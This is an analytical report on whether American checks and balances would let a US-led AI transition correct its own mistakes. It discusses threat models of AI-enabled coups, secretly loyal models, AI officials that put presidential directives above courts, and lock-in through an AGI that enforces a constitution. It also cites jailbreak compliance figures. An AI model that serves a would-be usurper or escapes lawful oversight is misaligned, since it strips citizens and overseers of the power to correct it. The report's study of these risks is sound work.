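# Whether American institutional pluralism makes a US-led AI transition self-correcting

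## What self-correction means and why the question arises

Companies and governments in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who expect AI to transform society want the United States to lead, partly because of how Americans divide power. The states, the courts, Congress, the press, voters and private associations can all act against one another and against the president. Such a country will still make serious mistakes with AI, but if it is *self-correcting*, it can detect and reverse them by ordinary means before the damage becomes permanent. Critics doubt that the United States has enough of this ability for the argument to hold, or that it would keep it once AI does most of the work that people do now.

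### The policy choice

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the case for an American lead in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It holds that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments, not the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and other measures to keep American models 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese laboratories that these measures would hold back.

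Not everyone accepts the premise. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online forum discussion from April 2025, a writer from neither the US nor China asked why so many people took the American advantage for granted. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work; USG is the US government.) One commenter pointed to voters, the free press, the judiciary and nonprofits. Another had a low opinion of the American leaders of the time, but expected the country to get a couple of chances to change direction radically before the long-term future was fixed, and thought China might get none.

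Correction matters so much to the argument because it removes the need to trust whoever holds office. If Americans can undo their government's mistakes and Chinese citizens cannot, an American lead looks safer even if the two governments blunder equally often, and securing it may justify a good deal of risk. If neither population can undo its government's mistakes, much of the reason to race disappears, because the case for racing then rests on the first decisions of whichever American leaders are in power when the AI systems arrive.

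In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) turn this into an objection to racing. They start from race advocates' own assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The few people in control of the system would hold the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

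This changes the incentives to race as well as the value of winning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that states instead face a trust dilemma once they account for the danger to their own political systems, along with the dangers of war and of losing control of the AI. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody races, and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 2.

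The objection depends on the assumption that AI would give the leading country a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals could keep pace and the leader might gain no such advantage. Presumably it would also be harder for a small group inside the leading country to gain one. Pluralism would then have a better chance, but there would also be less reason to race.

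### Four terms

*Institutional pluralism* is the division of power among bodies that can act against one another. Advocates of an American lead often mean the three branches of the federal government. Katzke and Futerman quote one such group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, praising a design in which the branches "share and constrain each other's authority". But the term also covers states, newspapers, voters and private associations, which often act before any federal branch does.

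*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions of *transformative AI*. The best known comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI might do that without matching human abilities in general. In this report, the term means AI that can replace human work widely enough to change society as much as industrialisation did, because the replacement of human work is what matters for the question of correction.

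Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that any transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could reverse it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Nobody could remove electricity today without catastrophic loss of life. Self-correction therefore has to mean reversing particular mistakes in how people build AI, who controls it and what they allow it to do, rather than removing AI itself.

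A *US-led transition* is a shift to transformative AI in which American companies and the American government hold the leading systems and make the main decisions. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every frontier laboratory is American and much of the world economy runs on American models. The definition doesn't specify how many American projects there are, but the number matters. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists greater concentration of power among the effects of merging the projects into one. It treats the strength of checks and balances inside such a project as an open question.

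The US could lead and still have a close rival. One participant in the forum discussion observed that the real choice is usually closer to one between a China that is 6 to 12 months behind and a China that is 3 to 6 months behind than one between AGI in America and AGI in China. American institutions would have to correct mistakes with that rival close behind, and officials could cite it as a reason not to stop.

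*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that the powerful may remain able to change a society but never choose to. It favors a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. The first definition is more useful for thinking about correction, because people under a ruler who could relent but never does are still locked in.

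The essay also describes how a dominant power could bring about lock-in. The power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution and build police and military robots that obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Any errors in the original constitution could then last indefinitely.

### Correction in five steps

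Most writing on the subject sorts whole political systems into two kinds. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of the historian's book, gives his version: democracies largely correct themselves, while in totalitarian states all information flows to a centre that cannot deal with it, and costly mistakes go uncorrected. That is too coarse to test. Correction is a sequence, and it can fail at any point:

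1. Someone detects the error. Insiders do most of this, because officials, contractors and employees see what outsiders cannot.
2. The error becomes public, usually through the press.
3. Someone with standing, meaning a recognised right to object, contests it. Private associations do much of this work, and state governments do some.
4. A body with authority decides. In the United States that is mostly Congress and the courts, with voters behind them.
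5. Those in power comply. This depends on the executive branch, and on the people in it who carry out orders.

The end of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records went through all five. For years the agency had secretly collected records of millions of Americans' calls under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Edward Snowden, a contractor, saw what it was doing and took documents to journalists, who published the first of them in June 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union and its New York counterpart sued the Director of National Intelligence on 11 June, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

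They could sue only because of the leak. The Supreme Court had thrown out an earlier challenge by Amnesty International and others to government surveillance because they could not show that the government was watching them. The new plaintiffs were current or former Verizon customers, and one of the leaked documents was an order for Verizon's records. The appeals court wrote that these plaintiffs "need not speculate" (quoted in emptywheel's blog post on the ruling, *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215*, 2015).

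In May 2015 that court held that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The timing helped because, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, Congress was already debating whether to renew the section, which would expire on 1 June. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215, and President Obama signed it in June.

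The act allowed a further 180 days for the transition, and the Department of Justice (2015) announced in August that the surveillance court had let collection continue until 28 November. The agency stopped the next day, as Nextgov reported in *NSA's bulk data program is shut down* (2015).

The *correction lag*, the time between a mistake and its effective reversal, was therefore almost two and a half years from the lawsuit, and much longer from the start of the programme. The case is also an easy test of the fifth step, because nobody had to force an unwilling president to obey. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Implementation of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015), in 2014 that office and the Justice Department had themselves recommended a way to end the programme. The first step depended on one contractor's willingness to break the secrecy rules.

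### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls the American system self-correcting may be making any of three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that American institutions correct errors now. The telephone records case and many others support it, although how long correction took and whose injuries were corrected varied enormously.

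A stronger claim is that American institutions correct errors before the damage is permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the main reason for doubt. AI that can do research might compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people think no faster and institutions keep to their usual schedules. The paper illustrates this by imagining the past century sped up tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

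They also give a more ordinary example from the pandemic. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At the tenfold rate, the two and a half years between the lawsuit over telephone records and the end of the programme would span about 25 years of technological change.

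The same authors say capable AI advisers might shorten some of these delays, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. How much the delay matters depends on the mistake. Americans could end the collection of telephone records about as easily in 2015 as in 2013, but two years would be too long to wait before objecting to an AGI that was already enforcing a constitution with its own police.

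The third claim is that the institutions would still correct errors once AI can replace most human work. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons to worry. First, democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. Second, Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If that need disappears, people lose their *economic leverage*, the influence they have because a government or an elite depends on their work, taxes or military service.

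American history cannot settle this third claim, because every past correction took place while the government still needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. A person can consistently accept the first claim, doubt the second and reject the third.

### Four positions

The debate has four main positions, and some writers hold more than one. Amodei, for instance, ranks the CCP as the gravest threat of AI-enabled tyranny and puts democracies with advanced AI second.

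- American institutions would find and reverse the serious mistakes of a US-led transition, a view with roots in Madison, Tocqueville and Popper.
- Those institutions work because rulers need people's labour and their willingness to carry out orders, so the checks could fail once AI supplies both.
- The checks are already weakening for political reasons that have little to do with AI, through the gradual process that political scientists call democratic backsliding.
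- People can build new checks into AI systems and the rules for using them, for example with *law-following AI*, which refuses illegal actions even when the person or body in charge of it orders them.

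## The view that American institutions would correct the mistakes

People who hold this view think that power in America is spread among so many people that somebody will notice a serious mistake with AI, have a reason to object and be able to force a change, even if Americans aren't unusually wise. The idea is much older than AI, and its best-known defenders worried about quite different problems.

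### Madison, Tocqueville and Popper

James Madison described the mechanism in *The Federalist 51* (1788), while defending the proposed Constitution. He assumed that officeholders would be ambitious and tried to make use of their ambition. He wanted each branch to have "a will of its own", so its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. He also wanted them to have personal motives to resist intrusion. Senators, for example, lose some of their own importance if they let a president take over the Senate's powers. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and these internal rivalries "auxiliary precautions" that experience had shown to be necessary.

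Americans divide power between the federal government and the states, and then among the branches of each, which Madison called a "double security". He thought a large country would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress everyone else. He expected the legislature to dominate and thought the executive might need strengthening. Anyone who applies his design to AI has to focus on restraining the executive instead, because the president commands the armed forces and the agencies that would use the most powerful systems.

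Madison wanted to stop any one group from taking all the power, which isn't quite the same as correcting errors. The main text on correcting errors is Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, which he wrote after touring the country in the early 1830s. He thought a democracy was more likely to make mistakes than a king or a nobility, but also more likely to correct them once it admitted them, because fewer entrenched interests opposed those of the majority. He called the Americans' ability to repair their own faults their "great privilege". He thought short terms of office helped, as did rivalry, since one corrupt official's ambition tends to expose another's.

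Tocqueville didn't expect Americans to correct their mistakes quickly. Someone in Philadelphia told him that cheap spirits caused almost all American crime. When he asked why legislators didn't tax brandy, he was told that they feared a revolt and the loss of their seats. American statesmen assured him that experience would eventually teach the people their true interests, and he thought this was often true. Legislators might avoid restricting a harmful but popular AI product for years for the same reasons.

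Tocqueville thought that a democracy learns only from experience, and that many nations may perish while they wait for the results of their errors. He therefore limited his argument to communities that can survive bad laws until they repeal them. He thought the United States was one, and it did have room for error, since it was so isolated that it managed with an army of 6,000. He was much less impressed by democracies in foreign affairs, where he thought they could neither keep their plans secret nor wait patiently for results. Competition with China over AI looks more like foreign affairs than the domestic lawmaking he admired.

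In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (The Economist, 1988), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the old question of who should rule with the question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He didn't claim that majorities are usually right, and he called dismissal by majority vote a "very imperfect procedure", but the best that anyone had invented. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), he had explained that the power of dismissal also matters between elections, because a government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content. It loses that incentive once it knows that they can't easily remove it.

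Popper wanted election day to be a judgment on a government that was fully responsible for its record, and he disliked coalitions because the partners share the blame. Madison's system has the same drawback. If a president, two chambers of Congress, the courts and fifty states all shape AI policy, voters can't easily tell whom to punish. Having more bodies that can object makes it easier to block a bad policy, but harder to hold anyone responsible for one that nobody blocked. Popper presumably thought the tradeoff worthwhile, since he held up the American two-party system as a good example.

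### How five institutions would catch a mistake

Suppose a federal agency starts using an AI system to decide disability claims, and the system wrongly denies claims from people with a rare illness.

States run their own benefit programmes. Some might use the same system, some a different one, and some might require a person to review every refusal. If people with the illness fare much better where a person reviews their claims, the comparison exposes the fault. This comparison would be impossible under a single national rule. The method also fails if Congress uses *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, to stop states from setting their own rules.

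Reporters might find the fault sooner. A contractor's engineer who saw the error rates before the launch could take them to a newspaper, and the agency would then have to explain why it went ahead.

A claimant who has lost money because of an agency's AI system can show a court an injury, and a federal judge can hear the claim even if the president objects. Madison expected permanent tenure to destroy judges' sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. The court can order the agency to hand over its test results and stop using the system. Few claimants could pay for such a case or work out what had gone wrong inside the model, so private associations would supply the lawyers and technical experts.

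If the agency still won't back down, voters can replace the president who defends it or elect a Congress that will cut off its funding. The prospect of losing an election may be enough to make the government change course because, as Popper argued, a government that can be voted out has a strong incentive to keep voters content.

These institutions can make up for one another's failures. If the engineer stays quiet, differences between states may still reveal the problem, and if Congress ignores it, a court may still act. Compliance, the last step, has the least backup, because many newspapers can publish a story and many people can sue over it, but there is only one executive branch to obey the ruling.

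The disability case is also easy to correct because the victims know that the agency has refused them, the harm shows up within months, and back payments can make up for much of it. But if a few people at a leading laboratory secretly trained its model to be loyal to them, nobody would have an injury to show a judge yet. Every state would be using the same model, so comparing states wouldn't expose the problem. Voters can't dismiss a company's chief executive. Discovering the secret loyalty would depend almost entirely on insiders and reporters, and if they missed it, the first sign of the mistake might be a seizure of power.

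### The argument as people make it about AI

The discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety, contains one of the fuller versions of the argument. Erich Grunewald, a participant, pointed out that Chinese state control of the media would make AI development there less transparent, so the world might never learn about reckless decisions or *warning shots*, incidents that reveal a danger while it is still small. Grunewald thought American checks could help by improving regulation, encouraging responsible decisions inside a government AI project, or stopping someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI.

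Another participant replied that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are equally opaque. That may be true of research results, but it's less true of scandals, because people who leave American companies can talk to reporters.

In the same discussion, Jackson Wagner pointed to independent American organisations, such as METR and Epoch, that studied advanced AI and its risks, and to employees who had left OpenAI over safety. Google staff had also protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and Microsoft employees had protested against a headset for soldiers. Wagner asked where the Chinese equivalents were.

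Mitchell Porter replied by citing a 2024 report from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and 11 key research groups. The gap in research was therefore smaller than Wagner had implied. But the number of papers doesn't show whether a Chinese engineer could publicly refuse military work and keep a career, which matters more for correcting mistakes.

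Wagner also predicted that American politics would change fast if AGI badly damaged ordinary people's economic position, and said the country might end up paying everyone a basic income while its leaders still praised capitalism. Another participant had expected China to share the gains more fairly, because American productivity growth had mostly enriched the wealthy for 50 years while working-class wages stagnated. Wagner replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and the military. Both predictions are guesses, but the one about China depends on its leadership changing its mind, while Wagner's depends only on Americans noticing that they have become poorer and still being able to vote.

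Anthropic makes the best-known recent argument for democratic leadership, but its *2028* paper says little about correction. It emphasises the CCP's use of AI for repression, and expects that repression to spread further once AI removes the need for human enforcers. It also compares safety practices. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that American companies currently take more care, but they don't show whether American institutions would find and reverse the errors those companies still make.

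The paper comes closest to that question when it lists "resilience", meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition, as one of four fronts of competition. Anthropic says that good policymaking in this period will be a critical advantage, but doesn't discuss it further. It argues that the lead it wants would give democracies time to set rules, but they would have to use that time. One of the paper's footnotes gives a discouraging example. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted American chips in data centres abroad, but the Senate still hadn't passed the bill when Anthropic published the paper in May.

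### How China handled COVID

The comparison with China is about institutions and doesn't depend on a clash of civilisations. A participant in the 2025 discussion cited Christian Welzel's 2011 analysis of survey data from 87 countries, in which Japan ranked above the United States and Britain in support for values such as personal autonomy and free expression. The difference between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge. Another participant mentioned Taiwan, where a mostly ethnic Chinese population votes in free elections under the rule of law.

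Grunewald's example of Chinese secrecy was the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. There was similar secrecy in the first weeks of the epidemic. At the end of December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned other doctors in a private chat about patients with an illness that resembled SARS. The police summoned him and made him sign a reprimand accusing him of spreading false statements. Officials didn't publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. Li died of the disease in February, and after a public outcry the authorities withdrew the reprimand.

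A doctor saw the danger early, but the public was not warned because local police treated the doctor's warning as an offence. Once the national leadership decided to act, it moved at a speed few democracies could match.

The end of zero-COVID is a more complicated case. For almost three years China used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stamp out every outbreak, which kept deaths very low for much of that time. Wagner, no admirer of the CCP, listed fewer COVID deaths among its possible benefits. By 2022 the Omicron variant was spreading too easily for this success to last. But Xi had tied his authority to the policy, no opposition party could campaign against it, and officials with doubts had good reason to keep quiet.

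In late November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December, at the start of winter, the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions, though many of the oldest people had not had a booster dose. Officials reported about 60,000 COVID deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while several outside estimates of total deaths from the wave exceed one million.

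A one-party state can reverse itself, and popular anger can help make it do so. Mitchell Porter had described this as the Chinese answer to dictatorship, in which the masses force the party back on track if a leader becomes unpopular enough. But the leadership kept the policy too long and then dropped it almost overnight, without first having a public debate about how to do so safely. A legislature or a free press could have forced that debate months earlier.

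Throughout the COVID pandemic, reporters exposed failures and states tried different rules, and voters replaced the president in 2020, yet more than a million Americans died. The pandemic is good evidence that bad news spreads more freely in the United States, but much weaker evidence that Americans act well on it.

### Whether Beijing would stop sooner

In June 2026 a LessWrong contributor argued that if the main danger is a superintelligence nobody controls, China may be more willing than the United States to stop it, because its regime is preoccupied with keeping power. The contributor took the idea from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, and cited several signs that the Chinese government already puts other goals ahead of speed. It had turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and had publicised court rulings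 that protect workers from replacement by AI, which makes AI less profitable for employers. It also seemed to be planning to place officials in companies and agencies to watch for AI that resists control. American laboratories, by contrast, had ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also offers some support for this. It describes Chinese rules that require companies to test consumer AI products before release. The host considered these rules stronger than any American requirement, though roughly in line with what leading American companies do anyway. China's national safety standards also mention loss of control explicitly. Beijing's refusal of chips is weaker evidence, because Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry.

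The obvious reply is that officials in such a system hide bad news. An inspector who finds a dangerous model may be blamed for it, or for slowing a project that superiors want to succeed, so it is safest to ignore the problem or apply a superficial fix. The June contributor conceded much of this and gave Chernobyl as the precedent. A worried Chinese engineer would have to warn the Party instead of the public, and hope that somebody there would listen. Li Wenliang's reprimand is a closer precedent, and it suggests that the first officials to hear a warning may punish the person who gives it before anyone senior learns of the problem.

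Fear of losing control would also lead the Party to correct only some mistakes. It has strong reason to stop an AI that might overthrow it, but no such reason to stop one that helps it watch and punish its critics, which is the outcome Anthropic most fears. China might well be quicker to shut down a rogue system that its leaders knew about, but people outside the laboratory would be more likely to learn about one in the United States.

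### Better than China, but good enough?

The view is fairly convincing as a comparison, because American institutions give more people the means to discover a mistake and the right to object to it. It is much weaker as an assurance that the United States would come through the transition safely.

A hypothetical example shows how American institutions could be much better than Chinese ones at correcting mistakes and still probably fail to correct them all. Suppose the leading country will make five mistakes with AI, each of which becomes permanent unless someone reverses it in time. If American institutions have an independent 80% chance of reversing each mistake, and Chinese institutions a 40% chance, the United States would reverse all five about 33% of the time and China about 1% of the time. The United States would be about 30 times as likely to avoid a permanent mistake, but would still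 make at least one about two-thirds of the time.

A supporter can fairly answer that no country can guarantee it will correct its mistakes. If AI will arrive on the same schedule whoever leads, comparing the countries is enough. But the disputed policy is often to race, and racing may change the odds. If haste cut the American figure for each mistake from 80% to 60%, the chance of escaping all five would fall from 33% to about 8%. Anthropic accepts that a close race could make governments reluctant to regulate, and it proposes a longer lead as the remedy. Someone who thinks the two countries could agree to slow down should compare an American victory with that agreement rather than with a Chinese victory.

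The older writers didn't promise safety either. Popper claimed only that democracy was the best procedure so far, and Tocqueville later wrote that a democratic society like America's might offer "singular facilities" for despotism.

The comparison also looks different from abroad. In *About the US vs. China argument*, a LessWrong exchange from before the 2024 presidential election, one participant called American democracy a strong reason to prefer American AGI, while doubting that the democracy would last. Another replied that people who live far from both countries are more likely to be bombed by the US than by China. American voters can remove a president who harms them, but foreigners benefit from American self-correction only when Americans care what happens to foreigners or suffer from the same mistake.

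In the 2025 discussion, a participant, sanyer, shared Katzke and Futerman's worry that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country. Another participant, mako yass, thought such a takeover would be nearly impossible to organise, because the plotters would need a team of first-rate researchers who were all willing to do something plainly illegal and dangerous, and who trusted one another not to back out or talk. Sanyer answered that the researchers could be AIs.

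## The view that the checks depend on people AI could replace

Sanyer's answer applies to soldiers, police officers and tax officials as much as to researchers. A president who wants to defy a court, or a company that wants to hide a dangerous model, needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, resign or call a reporter. People who hold the second position think American checks and balances work largely because the powerful need this help. If AI could provide it instead, the Constitution might stop restraining anyone, even if its text stayed the same.

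### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. They depend on *human cooperation*, the willingness of soldiers, civil servants, engineers and other workers to carry out orders, and those people have some power to refuse.

On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of soldiers who had seized power in Ghana. They ended up handing it back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread that the rest of society wouldn't work with them. If AI had been able to do everyone else's work, the soldiers might not have had to give up power.

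Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies. But leaders will want loyal systems and may get them. In one of its illustrative scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first. The press protests and officials resign, but the AI systems take over the officials' work, and the courts, under pressure, let it happen. A president today would have to find thousands of people willing to replace those officials.

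Forethought's argument is about obedience, but Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (April 2025) is about money. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because good engineers were hard to replace. Governments build schools and run fair courts partly because educated, secure people produce more that the government can tax.

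Once AI can do the work more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine think this would be a problem even if some jobs stayed human. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that share grew much larger, to something like oil's share in some oil states, they would take it as a sign that the problem had arrived.

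But the second reason doesn't disappear so easily, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote. Drago and Laine accept that this matters. They expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to stop investing in their people, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid this. Their argument therefore partly supports people who want a democracy to lead. Anyone who argues that American democracy would fail too has to explain why votes would stop counting.

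*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation that doesn't require anyone to want power. It distinguishes explicit control, such as voting, from the implicit pressure people exert because states need their taxes, military service and work. It suggests that the implicit pressure may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. For example, about 60% of American output has gone to labour for over a century.

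Governments would have ordinary reasons to stop depending on people. AI would cost less than officials, wouldn't take bribes and would help governments keep up with foreign rivals. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Citizens would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters would struggle to understand or criticise the results. A government that needed citizens' work less would also lose less by ignoring them.

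Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that checks and balances among the economy, culture and the state would be enough to stop this. The influence these have on one another can do harm as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that used to depend on them. So even if Americans vote themselves a basic income, as Wagner predicts, they could still end up with less power.

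Their third reason, that the pressure to use AI affects every part of society at once, applies most directly to American institutions. Institutions can make up for one another's failures only if they fail separately. Congress, the courts and the fifty states may not fail separately if they all come to rely on AI for the same reasons, and perhaps on the same few companies' models.

### Elections that no longer matter

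Hadshar developed the point about voting further in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Elections might continue, Hadshar argued, but technology could change so much between them that they would have little influence, and lobbying and misinformation could distort the results.

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, host Zershaaneh Qureshi couldn't see why Americans would give up political rights that people had fought hard to win. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote, but described how it could become worthless. In this scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay voters the most, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide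 foreign policy, choose what to invest in and influence what people believe.

Hadshar's voters can still dismiss the president, as Popper wanted, but not the people who make the important decisions.

The scenario doesn't fully fit the United States. American parties choose most of their candidates in primaries, where millions of people vote, so a small group would have trouble keeping every hostile candidate off the ballot. The scenario also assumes that voters who have lost their jobs to AI would be content with payments and not turn against the companies responsible. Qureshi thought they would distrust those companies. Hadshar replied that they might vote on other questions, such as the size of the payments or whether AI systems should have rights, and not notice that they needed stronger political checks.

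### The people behind each institution

These writers mostly discuss governments and economies in general. Asking which people each American institution relies on helps show how their argument applies to it.

Courts need officials who will obey them. Alexander Hamilton conceded in *The Federalist 78* that judges depend on the executive branch even to carry out their rulings. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president. If a judge orders an agency to stop using a faulty AI system for disability claims, somebody at the agency has to switch it off. Officials usually obey, out of professional duty or fear of punishment for contempt. If AI systems ran the agency and put the president's instructions first, the judge would have far fewer people to appeal to or punish.

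**States** and their local governments raise much of their money by taxing residents' earnings, spending and property. If wages collapsed and profits went to a few companies, many states would need federal money, and Washington could attach conditions to it. States can also refuse to help enforce federal law, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state officers to do so. That refusal matters because federal agencies often have too few officers of their own, but it would matter much less if AI could do the work.

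**Newspapers** need sources inside the government and its contractors. If AI had tested the disability system, there might be no engineer to tell a reporter about the error rates, and Hadshar points out that AI systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing. AI might keep better records than people do, which would help an investigator. But a reporter can't force an agency to hand over those records, and a court or congressional committee that tried would again need officials to comply.

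**Elections** depend on the loser's subordinates accepting the result. At noon on 20 January after an election, soldiers and officials start taking orders from the new president, whatever the old one wants. AI systems would do the same if their developers had trained them to obey whoever lawfully holds the office, but not if they had trained them to obey a particular person. Cancelling an election would also badly harm a government today, because people could strike or rebel. Hadshar doesn't think a cancelled election is the most likely outcome, but asks what a government would lose by cancelling one if it no longer needed anyone's work and had a fully automated army.

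Protests can work by persuasion or by disruption. A general strike stops the economy, and a large crowd forces the government either to give way or to send police or soldiers against people much like themselves. As Kulveit and colleagues note, a government can't do too much harm to the groups it recruits its security forces from. If AI took over most work, protesters could still persuade people but would lose much of their power to disrupt.

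Court rulings and transfers of power depend on officials and officers in particular positions, while state taxes and general strikes depend on most of the workforce, so AI could weaken some checks years before others. A government might automate its main agencies while most Americans still had jobs and could strike. Or millions of people might lose their jobs while the army remained human and loyal to the Constitution. The danger is greatest if AI has replaced both groups.

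Human discretion can also keep mistakes from being corrected. An official who can delay an illegal order can also delay complying with a court order to stop breaking the law, and a police force can ignore the rights of people it dislikes. AI that reliably obeyed the courts would correct such mistakes faster than people do. So replacing officials with AI doesn't have to weaken the courts, but it makes it much more important whom the AI obeys.

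### How capable the AI would have to be

The arguments need different things to happen, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

| Source | What AI must be able to do | Must someone seek power? | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Surpass top human experts in fields that matter for political control, and do physical work such as a soldier's | Yes | Davidson guesses about 10% for the United States |
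| Kulveit and colleagues | Compete with people in almost all of their roles, with no sudden jump in ability | No | A "substantial risk" |
| The Intelligence Curse | Do most jobs more cheaply than people | No | The default, unless people change the incentives |
| 80,000 Hours | Automate most or all human work | Not necessarily, but it makes things worse | Far from certain, but likely enough to be very concerning |

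In April 2025, Forethought described the AI it had in mind as far more capable than the systems of the time, but reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. Two of the three main dangers Forethought identified also require governments and armies to use the AI.

80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When the survey asked about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. Such different answers to similar questions are a reason not to put much confidence in either date. Hadshar said in the December interview that extreme concentration of power wouldn't be a great concern if AI stopped improving at that point.

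On AXRP in August 2025, Davidson gave the 10% figure for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and called it "very made up". Davidson thought some of the conditions were likely, with a few companies probably developing the most powerful systems and their leaders probably wanting more influence. But a leader would also have to do something egregious and succeed, and Davidson suggested about 40% for each of these steps. Together they give 16%, and less after allowing for the other conditions. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because the danger could come from either a company or the government. In another 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimated 10% over the next 30 years.

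That figure covers only coups, not the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe or Hadshar's scenario in which elections no longer matter. Someone who finds those plausible should put the overall chance that American checks fail above 10%.

### Human enforcers in China and the United States

Anthropic argues for an American lead from a very similar premise, that the need for human enforcers has limited authoritarian rulers and that AI could remove this limit. Its example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone.

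The premise applies to democracies as well as autocracies, because any government needs a lot of people to watch and punish a large population. If AI could free the CCP from depending on police officers and informers, it could also free an American president who wanted to break the law from depending on soldiers and federal agents. Amodei accepts that democracies face this danger too.

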